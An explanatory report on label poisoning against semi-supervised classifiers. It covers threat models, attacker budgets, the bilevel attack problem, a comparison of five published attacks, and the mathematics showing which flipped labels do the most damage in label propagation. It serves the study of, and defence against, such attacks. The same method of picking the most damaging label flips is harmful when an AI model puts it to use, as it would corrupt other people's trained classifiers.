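# Label poisoning attacks on semi-supervised learning: the threat model and the main kinds of attack

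## What is semi-supervised learning, and what counts as label poisoning?

Semi-supervised learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a classifier on a small set of examples labeled with their class and a much larger set of unlabeled examples. It sits between supervised learning, where every training example has a label, and unsupervised learning, where none does. In a label poisoning attack, someone deliberately replaces a few of the given labels with wrong ones before training begins, and the error then spreads during training to inputs the attacker never touched.

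Semi-supervised learning exists because labels cost more than data. A web crawler can collect thousands of photographs for almost nothing, but a person has to look at each one and write down what it shows. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) note in *FixMatch* that the cost can be extreme when the labelling needs an expert such as a doctor. They tested their method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes (cats, dogs, ships and so on) with 50,000 training images. Given labels for only forty of those images, four per class, their network classified 88.61 per cent of the test photographs correctly. With 250 labels, it classified 94.93 per cent correctly.

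The other 49,960 photographs help because the learner assumes that similar inputs mostly belong to the same class. Where this assumption fails, unlabelled data don't help and may make the classifier worse. Suppose one labelled photograph shows a ginger cat on a sofa, a second, unlabelled photograph looks much like it, and a third, also unlabelled, looks like the second but not much like the first. The label "cat" can still spread to the third photograph through the second. A wrong label spreads in the same way, so if the first photograph were labelled "dog", the learner would label the other two "dog" as well.

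With so few labels, the choice of which examples to label also matters a good deal. Over five different splits of the data, the error rate of one version of FixMatch had a spread of 3.35 percentage points with forty labels and 0.15 points with 4,000. None of those runs involved an attack, and part of the larger spread probably comes from which forty photographs happened to have labels.

### Three kinds of learner

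Label propagation works on a similarity graph, a network in which each input is a node and each link is weighted by how alike two inputs are. In *Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2021) divide the work into two steps, building the graph over all the inputs, labelled and unlabelled, and then inferring the missing labels from it. In the second step, each unlabelled input takes the weighted average of its neighbours' labels. Most of those neighbours have no label at the start, so the computation repeats until the values settle. The given labels stay fixed throughout. A close variant, label spreading, lets a given label shift towards its neighbours' labels, which is useful when the given label is wrong. The results of both methods depend on the graph and the given labels, so it is important to choose a good measure of similarity. The distance between raw pixels,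 for example, is a poor measure for photographs.

A graph neural network usually starts from a graph that comes with the data, such as scientific papers that cite one another or people who know one another. Each node has features, such as the words of a paper. The network classifies a node by repeatedly combining its features with those of its neighbours, and training adjusts the network's parameters to fit the few labelled nodes. The network therefore passes features along the links, rather than labels as in label propagation. A label can still affect distant nodes because training on it changes parameters that all the nodes share. Many of these networks rely on homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to belong to the same class. For example, papers on immunology mostly cite other papers on immunology. Song and colleagues place the rise of graph neural networks in the phase of semi-supervised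 learning that began after 2015.

Networks that train on pseudo-labels need no graph. A pseudo-label is a label that the learner guesses for an unlabelled input and then trains on as if a person had supplied it. In FixMatch, the network first computes a probability for each class from a slightly mirrored or shifted copy of an unlabelled photograph. If the highest probability reaches 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label, and training pushes the network to give the same class to a heavily distorted copy of the photograph. Otherwise, FixMatch skips the photograph in that round. Few guesses reach the threshold early on and more do later, so the network learns mostly from the forty labelled photographs at the start, when it is forming the patterns it will use to classify later inputs.

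These types of learner can overlap. *A Survey of Data-Efficient Graph Learning* (2024) describes pseudo-labels as a popular method for graph data too, so a single system may both pass information along links and train on its own guesses.

### Transductive and inductive learning

Semi-supervised learning can be transductive or inductive. In transductive learning, the learner only infers labels for the unlabelled data it already has, such as the 49,960 unlabelled photographs in the collection of 50,000. In inductive learning, the learner produces a model that can classify any new input, such as a photograph taken tomorrow. The 88.61 per cent above is an inductive result, since the test photographs were not used in training.

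According to Song and colleagues, most graph-based methods are transductive, and in most scenarios they predict more accurately than inductive ones. They often take more resources to train, especially when large amounts of new data keep arriving. Transductive learning can also be the first stage of inductive learning, as in *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers* (Franci, Cordy and colleagues, 2022). A graph-based learner first infers the missing labels, and an ordinary supervised model then trains on the given and inferred labels together.

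The damage from an attack is measured by counting mistakes on the 49,960 photographs in the transductive case and on new photographs in the inductive case. In the two-stage arrangement, a flipped label causes mistakes on new photographs only if its effect persists after the second model is trained.

### What counts as label poisoning

In label poisoning, an attacker changes the labels of some labelled training inputs before the learner trains on them, but leaves the inputs unchanged. Replacing a label with a wrong one is called a flip, and the attacker's budget is the maximum number or share of labels they may flip. If there are more than two classes, the attacker also chooses which wrong class to assign.

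*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) has much the same definition for supervised learning, and Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, likewise treat label flips and manipulated input features as separate methods. The separation takes more care in semi-supervised learning, because there is more to tamper with. An attacker may change:

- the features of a training input. Liu, Si and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, describe how an attacker could move a labelled input away from the unlabelled group around it and move inputs of the other class closer. Every label is still correct, but the similarity graph has changed and the group takes the wrong class.
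- the links of a graph. In label propagation the learner usually computes the links from the features, so this comes to much the same thing as changing features. A citation network is different: its links are data in their own right, and an attacker can add or delete one without touching a word of any paper.
- the pool of unlabelled inputs. Someone who uploads photographs to a site from which the learner collects its material needs no access to the forty labels.
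- an input at test time. The model has already finished training, and the attacker alters a new photograph so that the model misreads it. Researchers call this evasion.

Franci and colleagues add corruption of the training algorithm itself, which is studied less often. None of these is label poisoning, though a real attacker might combine several.

Accidental label noise is harder to distinguish from poisoning, because both can produce the same training file with some wrong labels. Definitions differ on whether poisoning must be intentional. Franci and colleagues define data poisoning as "intentional or unintentional" alteration of training data. The narrower definition, which requires intent, is more useful for studying attacks, because an attacker chooses which labels to get wrong, unlike someone who mislabels data by accident.

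Label poisoning is deliberate, while label noise is accidental. A tired annotator who marks two blurry cats as dogs has introduced noise, even though a learner trained on those labels would come out the same if an attacker had picked the same two photographs. Usually, though, accidental and deliberate errors fall on different examples. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, simulated both kinds of error against the support vector machine, a supervised classifier that separates two classes with as wide a gap as it can. Their "thoughtless" labeller mislabelled the examples nearest the boundary between the classes, where confusion is natural, while their "malicious" labeller mislabelled those farthest from it, which nobody would honestly confuse. On two artificial data sets, the thoughtless errors did the least harm, the malicious ones did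 more, and flips chosen by an optimisation method did more still. With 20 of 100 labels flipped, the optimised flips raised the error of one classifier from 3.2 to 32.4 per cent, while 20 random flips hardly changed it.

That tolerance of random error may not extend to a learner with forty labels, where each class has only three other examples to offset a wrong label. Still, the experiment shows why research on accidental noise cannot replace research on attacks. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) notes that most of the literature deals with accidental noise.

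The malicious annotator is a clear case of label poisoning, even though an annotator who labels a cat "dog" from the beginning doesn't replace a correct label. It makes sense to count this as a flip, measured against the label an honest annotator would have given. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022) lists some ways an attacker could come to supply labels. If a spam filter learns from its users' reports, an attacker can hold an account. Some services ask the people who submit files to confirm or correct the verdict, as one online detector of malicious PDF documents did. In such cases the attacker may well have written the email or file too, and the attack then involves more than labels.

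Now suppose an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a cat, and the annotator correctly labels it "cat". This is feature poisoning, and specialists call it a clean-label attack. The pattern can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a later input carries the same pattern. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* notes that, from the victim's perspective, flipped labels are by contrast not clean, but they leave no suspicious marks in the data. A reviewer can catch a flip only by comparing the picture with its label. Replacing the picture of a cat with one of a dog and keeping the label "cat" produces the same mismatch, but by the definition it is still a change to the input.

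Finally, a wrong pseudo-label is not in itself label poisoning. A network may classify an unlabelled photograph of a cat as a dog with 96 per cent confidence and then train on that label, but such mistakes also happen without an attacker. An attack on the given labels or the unlabelled photographs can cause the mistake, and the poisoning is then whatever the attacker changed. Breaking into the system and editing the stored pseudo-labels would also fall outside the definition used here, because pseudo-labels are not given labels.

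### From spam filters to semi-supervised learning

Label flipping began as a problem for supervised classifiers. *BadLabel* (2023) traces the earliest attacks to 2010 work on spam filters by Barreno and colleagues, in which harmless emails were labeled "spam". In what they called a preliminary study, *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) showed that an attacker who controls some of the training data could subvert a support vector machine. They also proposed a simple correction to make the classifier more robust.

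Xiao, Xiao and Eckert then defined the problem as most later work has: find the combination of label flips, within a given budget, that makes the trained classifier err most. They tested their method on ten real data sets with 200 training examples each. On many of them, 20 flips raised the error rate of one type of support vector machine to 50 per cent, no better than chance. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues later extended the attacks. Their paper mentions semi-supervised learning as a possible use for the method, not as a target of attack, because reversing the search for the most harmful labels might find good labels for unlabelled data. According to *BadLabel*, other researchers applied label flips to further linear classifiers in 2017 and 2018.

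In 2019, Liu and colleagues published what they described as the first systematic study of data poisoning against graph-based semi-supervised learning. Most earlier attacks on graph neural networks targeted models that had already been trained. Liu and colleagues attacked label propagation before the learner had inferred any labels. In one experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the learner had to tell two classes apart with only 50 of 50,000 training images labelled. Flipping two of those labels raised the error to about 50 per cent.

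Two labels in 50 is 4 per cent, compared with the 10 per cent that Xiao, Xiao and Eckert needed. The data and the learners differ too much for this to prove that semi-supervised learning is more vulnerable. The absolute number is more informative, since the attacker had to change only two labels in a training set of 50,000 images.

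## What is the attacker assumed to want, know and control?

Flipping two of 50 labels can ruin a classifier only if the attacker has enough information to pick the right two. In their tests on handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the true class of every unlabelled image and the exact setting that the learner used to build its similarity graph. (They report two flips in the abstract but three in their account of the experiment.) An attacker who knew less might have needed more flips. Papers on poisoning therefore include a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants and knows, which data the attacker can change, and when.

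### What the attacker wants

The main label poisoning attacks on semi-supervised learning are indiscriminate, meaning that the attacker wants to raise the overall error rate and doesn't care which inputs the learner gets wrong.

A targeted attack changes the prediction for chosen inputs or classes. For example, an attacker who wants sevens to pass for ones can relabel some sevens as ones. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022) tested this flip, and also relabelled dogs as cats, in a setting where several parties train one model without pooling their data. Liu and colleagues point out that their formula would also cover targeted attacks. The attacker would fill in the labels they want the learner to infer, then look for flips that bring the learner closer to those labels instead of further from the true ones. Liu and colleagues did not test this.

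The direction of the flips doesn't always reveal the goal. LafAK, an attack on graph neural networks that Zhang and co-workers published in 2020, aims to lower overall accuracy, but it looks targeted because it flips labels only between the two most common classes in the data. It has this restriction because the method supports only two classes, as Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski explain in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs* (2024).

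An attacker may instead want to plant a backdoor. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ma and Dai, 2026) describes a backdoored graph model as one that assigns the attacker's chosen class to any test node carrying the attacker's pattern. Backdoor attacks usually change inputs as well, because the model has to learn the pattern from its training data. None of the label-flipping attacks compared below is a backdoor attack.

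The motives suggested for label poisoning don't match the attacks studied very well. Lingam and colleagues suggest that someone might poison labels in a recommendation or advertising system to gain an advantage over competitors. A seller who did this would have a targeted goal, because more mistakes everywhere would not particularly favour their products. Indiscriminate attacks suit a saboteur, or a researcher who wants to know how fragile a learner is.

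### What the attacker knows

An attacker might know any of the following:

- the inputs, both labelled and unlabelled, and the links between them if the data form a graph.
- the given labels. To flip a label, the attacker needs at least to know what it currently is.
- the true labels of the unlabelled inputs. These would let the attacker count exactly how many mistakes a set of flips causes. Nobody who needs semi-supervised learning has them, but an attacker can run a learner on the clean data and use its guesses instead. Liu and colleagues found that this cost their attacker very little.
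- the learning algorithm and its hyperparameters, which are settings that the person training the model chooses beforehand. In label propagation, one hyperparameter controls how quickly the similarity between two inputs falls as the distance between them grows.

Researchers often summarize all these assumptions by calling an attacker white-box if it can see inside the system and black-box if it can't. The terms come from computer security and have lost most of their meaning in label poisoning.

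Franci and colleagues call their attack black-box because the attacker doesn't know which graph-based algorithm will infer the missing labels, or which supervised model will train on the result. Their threat model does give the attacker every input and every given label, and their method starts by computing the similarity of each pair of inputs from their features, although they write that label poisoning needs no knowledge of those features. The attacker never alters a feature and could use a table of similarities instead, but an attacker who has neither the features nor the table can't carry out the attack. The attacker must also guess how the learner measures similarity. Both graph-based learners in their experiments used the same family of similarity function as the attack, so the results don't show how well it works when the guess is wrong.

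Liu, Huang and Yi (2022), in *Adversarial Label Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks via Label Propagation*, also call their method black-box, but for a different reason. It doesn't use the neural network's parameters, whereas they describe LafAK as white-box because it does. But a poisoning attacker acts before training, when the network has no trained parameters. According to Lingam and colleagues, LafAK computes the parameters of a simplified network from the features, links and labels. Anyone with those data could do this without access to the victim's network.

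*Adversarial Attacks on Locally Private Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses "white-box" for an attacker who knows the nodes' labels but not their features, while another paper uses "black-box" for an attacker who has the features. Because papers use these terms inconsistently, it is safer to list what each attacker needs.

Lingam and colleagues do list it. Their attacker always knows the features, and they distinguish three cases:

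- the attacker also knows all the links and all the true labels.
- the attacker knows the links and the training labels, but has only predicted labels for the other nodes.
- the attacker knows all the true labels but none of the links.

Most of their results concern an attacker who knows everything. They defend this as a way to measure a model's worst-case robustness, whether or not anyone could carry out the attack. This is reasonable, but it means their main figures are a better measure of the learner's weakness than of the danger from any particular attacker.

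An attack that is said to work without some piece of knowledge may still use it in some experiments. Liu, Huang and Yi say that their attacker doesn't need the links of the graph. The only tests that support this are those that left the links out completely, where the attack worked about as well as the versions with links. In their comparison with LafAK, every version of their attack used the links to estimate the missing labels.

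### Which labels the attacker can change, and when

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker a budget for the number of labels they can change, measured as the Hamming distance between the clean and poisoned lists of labels. It sets a separate budget for added or deleted links. When the link budget is zero, the attack is label poisoning as this report defines it.

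With seven classes, each flip has six possible outcomes. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, 2026) therefore splits the attacker's task into choosing nodes and choosing their new labels. Some attacks avoid most of the work of choosing new labels. Liu, Huang and Yi, for example, change every selected label to the data set's highest-numbered class, which is an arbitrary choice. Lingam and colleagues found that the two-class versions of their attacks often did more damage in practice, even though an attacker free to pick any wrong class can do everything a two-class attacker can and more.

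It also matters whether the attacker can change the validation labels, which are typically used to decide when to stop training a graph neural network and which hyperparameters to keep. According to Lingam and colleagues, earlier tests of label poisoning on these models all left the validation labels clean. On Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 scientific papers, the usual split was 140 training labels and 500 validation labels. A defender could discard the 140 possibly poisoned labels and train on the 500 clean ones. Lingam and colleagues therefore made the two sets equal in size and let the attacker flip labels in both. Every attack they tested was more effective when it could also flip validation labels.

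The attacker acts once, before training, and never sees the finished model. The learner then trains from scratch on the poisoned labels. Real systems may not work this way. If a spam filter retrains every week on new user reports, an attacker can see the effect of one batch of false reports and adjust the next. The attacks compared below don't adapt in this way, so their results may understate what a patient attacker could achieve.

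### The attack as an optimisation problem

Under these assumptions, the attacker has to choose at most $k$ flips so that the learner makes as many mistakes as possible after training. Let $y_L$ be the list of given labels and $\tilde{y}_L$ the same list after the flips. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters that training adjusts. The problem is then

$$\max_{\tilde{y}_L}\ \mathrm{Error}\big(\theta^*(\tilde{y}_L)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(\tilde{y}_L, y_L) \le k,$$

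$$\text{where} \quad \theta^*(\tilde{y}_L) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{Loss}(\theta;\, \tilde{y}_L).$$

The function $d$ counts the positions where the two lists differ. $\mathrm{Loss}$ measures how badly the model fits the labels it trains on, and $\mathrm{Error}$ counts its mistakes on the unlabelled inputs. The second line describes the learner, which finds the parameters $\theta^*$ that best fit the labels, whether or not they are poisoned. The first line describes the attacker, who wants the list of labels for which $\theta^*$ makes the most mistakes on the unlabelled inputs.

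Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem, because one optimisation sits inside another. To judge a set of flips, the attacker has to solve the learner's own optimisation problem with those flips included, and do so again for each new set.

With 140 labels and two classes, an attacker can choose seven labels to flip in about 180 billion ways. With seven classes, each flipped label can take six wrong values, so there are about 50 million billion possibilities. Testing each one would require training a network. Lingam and colleagues tried every possibility on a tiny version of Cora-ML and found that one well-chosen flip cut the accuracy of a graph convolutional network, a common type of graph neural network, from about 81 to 64 per cent. Such an exhaustive search is infeasible on data of ordinary size with more than a few flips.

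For label propagation, the inner problem is easy. The inferred labels equal a fixed table of numbers multiplied by the given labels, so the attacker can compute the effect of any flip without retraining, which reduces the two levels to one. The attacker still has to find the best combination of flips, which Liu and colleagues class as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. For graph neural networks, both levels are hard. Lingam and colleagues observe that even the learner's half of the problem often has no tractable exact solution, so every practical attack relies on approximation.

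Defenders sometimes work with a similar but different problem. In the version used by Bissessur and colleagues, the adversary picks the labels that the current model fits worst, while the learner adjusts the model to fit them. They measure the damage on the labelled nodes themselves. The labels that the model fits worst are not necessarily the ones that would cause the most mistakes on other nodes, so a defence that trains on them prepares for a somewhat different attacker from the one in the bilevel problem.

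### Five attacks compared

Poisoning attacks in general differ in more ways than these. Mohus and colleagues separate attackers who want to damage a model's general performance from those who want it to behave in a specific way on some inputs. They also separate attackers who control only the data from those who control part of the training process. Franci and colleagues distinguish changing existing data from injecting new data. Liu and colleagues describe attacks in terms of the learning algorithm, the task, the attacker's knowledge, the kind of data changed and the limit on the changes.

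In all five attacks in the table, the attacker controls only the labels of existing data. The attacks are indiscriminate and take place before training. They differ in what the attacker needs to know and, above all, in how the attacker picks which labels to flip.

| Attack | Learner under attack | Knowledge needed besides inputs and given labels | Flips allowed | Budget in tests | How the attacker picks the flips |
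|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2019 | Label propagation | The learner's settings, plus true or estimated labels of the unlabelled inputs | Between two classes | Up to 29 of 1,000 labels in one test | Search |
| Franci and colleagues, 2022 | Label propagation or label spreading, with or without a supervised model afterwards | None, but the attacker must guess the similarity measure | Between two classes | 5 to 20 per cent | Influence ranking |
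| LafAK, 2020 | Graph convolutional network | Links and true labels | Between the two most common classes | Up to 50 per cent in tests by Liu, Huang and Yi | Surrogate: a simplified network |
| Liu, Huang and Yi, 2022 | Several graph neural networks | Estimated labels; links optional | From any class to one fixed class | Up to 50 per cent | Surrogate: label propagation |
| Lingam and colleagues, 2024 | Several graph neural networks | Links and true labels in the main tests | Between two classes or among all | 5 to 30 per cent | Surrogate: a simplified network; one variant uses the real network |

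The last column gives the most useful division. In a search, the attacker compares flips by their effect on the learner's output and looks for the most damaging combination. With influence ranking, the attacker scores each label by how many unlabelled inputs depend on it and flips the highest-scoring labels. With a surrogate, the attacker finds the best flips against a simpler model and relies on the damage carrying over to the real learner. Lingam et al. and Bissessur et al. also group attacks by how they approximate the bilevel problem, which gives nearly the same division.

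The groups overlap somewhat. An attacker who uses a surrogate still has to search or rank to choose which labels to flip, and one version of Lingam and colleagues' attack ends with a simple ranking of the labels. Surrogate attacks differ from the others because they add the risk that the simpler model and the real learner respond differently to the same flips.

Crude attacks that need much less knowledge serve as a baseline. An attacker can flip labels at random, or flip the labels of the nodes with the most links, as suggested in the locally private graph study. Any attack that needs the full data set and hours of computation should beat these baselines, but Lingam and colleagues found that some published attacks did not when tested fairly.

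### Who could change the labels?

Labels come from many sources, including crowd workers, annotation contractors, and users who supply them unprompted by reporting spam. Lingam and colleagues also list participants in federated learning, who each label their own data, and the internet, where developers collect labels without careful checks. Mohus and colleagues, writing about generative models, mention insiders with access to the data and people who release tainted data sets as open-source contributions.

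Few of these people resemble the attacker in the formal problem. Franci and colleagues let their attacker alter any of the given labels, whereas a crowd worker can alter only those in their own batch. If a worker receives 28 of the 140 labels in Cora-ML at random, the batch will contain on average between one and two of the seven labels most worth flipping. The worker also can't see the other 112 labels, and may never see the unlabelled inputs, so they have little basis for judging which labels matter. A realistic version of the problem would restrict the flips to the labels that a given person handles, and the same number of flips could then do no more damage than in the formal problem.

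A federated participant similarly has full control over some labels and can't see the rest. Users who file false reports may have a different advantage, because one person can open many accounts, but they still don't know what everyone else reported.

Someone who prepares or publishes the whole data set fits the assumptions, because they have all the inputs, links and labels and can change any label they like. But they can also change the inputs and links, so they have no obvious reason to change only the labels, unless other changes would be easier to notice. A closer match is an insider who is permitted to change only the label file, or an outsider who downloads the data and then breaks into a labelling service.

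If a data set's inputs and links are public, any attacker, such as a crowd worker, can download them and compute similarities. A crowd worker would then know nearly as much as Franci and colleagues' attacker, but would still have access to only one batch of labels.

Evidence that people have done this in practice is less direct than the experimental evidence. Franci and colleagues list settings where researchers have observed poisoning, and the news event they cite is Microsoft's chatbot, which Twitter users taught to swear in 2016. Those users fed the chatbot text, not wrong labels, and needed no optimisation. Lingam and colleagues rely on work by Carlini and others in 2023, which showed that poisoning data sets collected from the web or from crowds is practical. That was a research demonstration about access to training data, and it doesn't show that anyone has chosen a few labels to mislead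 a semi-supervised learner. Lingam and colleagues also concede that their threat models may not always be easy to put into practice.

### Are budgets of 20 or 30 per cent realistic?

Semi-supervised learning uses so few labels that an attacker could plausibly have access to a large percentage of them. With 140 labels on Cora-ML, a budget of 5 per cent means seven flips and a budget of 30 per cent means 42, which one person could make without much trouble. If four annotators share the 140 labels equally, each controls 25 per cent.

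Keeping the flips hidden is harder, for the same reason. At one minute per label, a reviewer could check all 140 in under two and a half hours. Even a quick sample would probably expose a large attack. If the attacker has flipped 42 labels, a reviewer who checks ten at random and recognises any that are wrong has a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one. With 28 flips, or 20 per cent of the labels, the chance is 90 per cent. With seven flips it falls to 41 per cent, and an attacker might accept that risk.

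Wrong labels are only slightly harder to detect in a larger set, because the chance of finding one in a random check depends mostly on the share of labels that are wrong. In one of Franci and colleagues' experiments, the learner had about 3,250 labelled images of ones and sevens, and the attacker could flip up to 650 of the labels. With that many flipped, ten images drawn at random would include at least one wrong label 89 per cent of the time, and a person looking at the images would easily notice it.

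These calculations assume that the reviewer can recognise a wrong label. Lingam and colleagues note that this is harder with graphs than with images, since nobody can see at a glance whether a node has the right label. The reviewer may have to read the paper that a node represents, and two careful readers may still disagree about its field. Ordinary disagreement also makes an attack harder to notice. If honest annotators get one label in twenty wrong, seven extra mistakes among 140 labels may look like a slightly worse batch than usual, though 42 would be difficult to explain. A budget of 20 or 30 per cent therefore makes sense mainly where nobody reviews the labels or where reviewers can't judge them.

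Another reason researchers test large budgets is to see how a learner's accuracy declines as the poisoning grows. This helps them compare learners, even at levels that no attacker could reach unnoticed. Lingam and colleagues report results up to 30 per cent "for the sake of completeness" and say that smaller budgets are probably more relevant in practice. Small budgets can still do serious harm. When Franci and colleagues tested label propagation with 650 labelled digits, flipping 5 per cent of the labels (about 32) raised the error rate on the unlabelled digits from 1.25 to 16.22 per cent.

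## Why can one wrong label change many predictions?

In label propagation, each prediction is a weighted vote of the given labels, and the weights depend only on the similarity graph. If one label carries a large weight in many of these votes, an attacker who flips it can reverse all of those predictions. Anyone who has the graph can calculate the weights exactly, so the spread of damage is easiest to see in label propagation.

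### How label propagation computes its predictions

Liu and colleagues attack a version of the method that dates from 2003, when Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, treated labels as numbers that should change as little as possible between similar inputs. Suppose there are two classes, written +1 and −1. (Zhu and colleagues used 1 and 0, which only changes the scale.) The learner first computes a similarity for each pair of inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$:

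$$S_{ij} = \exp\left(-\gamma \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2\right)$$

The hyperparameter $\gamma$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. If $\gamma$ is 1, two inputs have a similarity of 0.78 at a distance of 0.5, 0.37 at a distance of 1, and 0.02 at a distance of 2.

Each input $i$ then gets a number $f_i$. For a labelled input, the learner holds this number at the given label. For the unlabelled inputs, it picks the numbers that make the following sum, called the energy, as small as possible:

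$$E(f) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2$$

Each pair of inputs adds to the energy if their numbers differ, and adds more if the inputs are similar. The sign of $f_i$ gives the predicted class, and the distance of $f_i$ from zero shows how one-sided the vote was.

At the minimum, the derivative of the energy with respect to each unlabelled $f_i$ is zero, which gives

$$f_i = \frac{\sum_j S_{ij} f_j}{\sum_j S_{ij}}.$$

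This is the weighted average of the neighbours' labels. There is one such equation for each unlabelled input, and the learner can solve them all together. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix whose entry $D_{ii}$ is the total similarity of input $i$ to all the inputs, and let the subscripts $u$ and $l$ pick out the unlabelled and labelled inputs. The equations become $D_{uu} f_u = S_{uu} f_u + S_{ul}\, y_l$, and so

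$$f_u = K y_l, \qquad K = (D_{uu} - S_{uu})^{-1} S_{ul}.$$

The matrix $K$ has a row for each unlabelled input and a column for each given label. The entry $K_{ij}$ is the influence of label $j$ on input $i$. $K$ doesn't depend on the labels' values, so flipping a label changes the votes but none of the influences.

The solution is simple because the learner can give each $f_i$ a fractional value. Zhu and colleagues point out that if every $f_i$ had to be a whole class, the problem would generally be NP-hard with more than two classes.

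### Influence as the outcome of a random walk

Zhu and colleagues also describe the solution as a random walk. A particle starts at an unlabelled input $i$ and moves to a neighbour $j$ with probability $S_{ij}/D_{ii}$, so it usually moves to a similar input. It keeps moving until it reaches a labelled input.

Let $H_{ij}$ be the chance that a particle starting at $i$ stops at label $j$. Its first step either takes it straight to $j$ or takes it to some unlabelled input $k$, from which the chance of stopping at $j$ is $H_{kj}$. Therefore

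$$H_{ij} = \frac{S_{ij}}{D_{ii}} + \sum_{k \in u} \frac{S_{ik}}{D_{ii}}\, H_{kj}.$$

Multiplying by $D_{ii}$ and collecting terms gives $(D_{uu} - S_{uu})H = S_{ul}$, so $H = K$. Each influence is therefore a probability, and the influences on each input add up to 1, as long as a particle can reach some label from every starting point. A prediction of 0.5 means the particle has a 75 per cent chance of stopping at a +1 label and a 25 per cent chance of stopping at a −1 label.

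The particle never goes past the first label it reaches. A labelled input can therefore shield the inputs behind it from labels further away.

### When does a flip reverse a prediction?

If an attacker flips label $j$ from $y_j$ to $-y_j$, the prediction for input $i$ changes from $f_i$ to

$$f_i' = f_i - 2K_{ij}\,y_j.$$

If the label disagreed with the prediction before the flip, the flip pushes the prediction further in the direction it already had. If the label agreed with it, the flip moves the prediction towards zero by $2K_{ij}$. The predicted class therefore reverses when the label agreed with the prediction and

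$$2K_{ij} > |f_i|.$$

A prediction can't exceed 1 in absolute value, so a label with more than half the influence on an input always decides that input's class. A much smaller influence is enough when the prediction is close to 0. If the prediction is 0.1, for example, flipping any label that agrees with it and has an influence above 0.05 can reverse it.

When an attacker flips several labels, the shifts in a prediction add up, but the numbers of predictions each flip reverses on its own don't. Suppose an input's prediction depends on three labels that agree, each with an influence of one third. Flipping one label moves the prediction from 1 to 0.33, which doesn't reverse it, but flipping two moves it to −0.33, which does.

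### A worked example

A small example has three labelled inputs, a (labelled +1), b and c (both labelled −1), and four unlabelled inputs, u1 to u4. A chain of links runs from a through u1, u2 and u3 to b. The first three links have weight 1, and the last, from u3 to b, has weight 0.2. The input u4 is linked to b with weight 1 and to c with weight 2.

| Input | Influence of a | Influence of b | Influence of c | Prediction | After flipping a | After flipping b | After flipping c |
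|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.75 | −1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| u2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| u3 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| u4 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −1 | −1 | −0.33 | 0.33 |

We can check the predictions against the averaging rule. For u3, the average is (1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × −1) / 1.2 = 0.25.

Flipping a reverses three predictions, flipping c reverses one, and flipping b reverses none. An attacker who chose the label with the most links would flip b, which has two while a and c have one each. An attacker who chose by total link weight would flip c. Both would miss a, which has the smallest total weight but is the only label with an easy route to u1, u2 and u3. Even u3, which is next to b and three steps from a, depends mostly on a because its link to b is so weak.

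Adding up each label's influence is also misleading. The total is 1.08 for b and 0.67 for c, yet only c can reverse a prediction by itself. Most of b's influence falls on inputs whose predictions already differ from b, and b has the smaller share of the influence on u4.

The value of $\gamma$ affects how concentrated the influence is. Zhu and colleagues show that when similarity falls off extremely quickly with distance, the learner in effect finds the unlabelled input closest to any labelled one, copies the label across, treats the new input as labelled, and repeats. Each prediction then depends on a single given label, and flipping that label reverses every prediction in the chain that starts from it. At the other extreme, when all inputs count as equally similar, every label has the same influence on every input, so all the predictions are identical. One flip then changes none of them,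 or all of them if the vote was almost tied.

The flip condition assumes that the learner separates the classes at zero. Zhu and colleagues found that this threshold worked badly on images of ones and twos, because most images were classified as ones. They got better results by adjusting the predictions to match the share of each class among the given labels. With this adjustment, a flip also changes the estimated shares. With five labels of each class, one flip lowers the estimated share of one class from 50 to 42 per cent under their formula, which shifts the dividing line for every unlabelled input.

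### What changes when the given labels can move?

Label propagation holds the given labels fixed because it assumes they are correct. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and, where the labels are in doubt, suggest attaching an extra node to each labelled input and moving the label to that node. The input can then take a value between its given label and its neighbours' values.

Label spreading, which Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues, in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, introduced soon afterwards, also loosens the hold on the given labels. It keeps a table $F$ with a score for every input and class, and updates it repeatedly:

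$$F(t+1) = \alpha A F(t) + (1-\alpha) Y$$

The table $Y$ contains the given labels, with a 1 for the given class of each labelled input and zeros elsewhere. The matrix $A = D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2}$ contains the similarities (with each input's similarity to itself set to zero), scaled down for inputs with high total similarity to others. In each round, an input takes a fraction $\alpha$ of its scores from its neighbours and $1-\alpha$ from its given label, if it has one. The scores settle at $(1-\alpha)(I - \alpha A)^{-1}Y$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and each input gets the class with the highest score.

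Zhou and colleagues show that this result also minimises a sum of two terms. The first penalises differences between neighbours, as the energy does in label propagation, and the second penalises departures from $Y$. They set $\alpha$ to 0.99, which gives the first term about 100 times the weight of the second.

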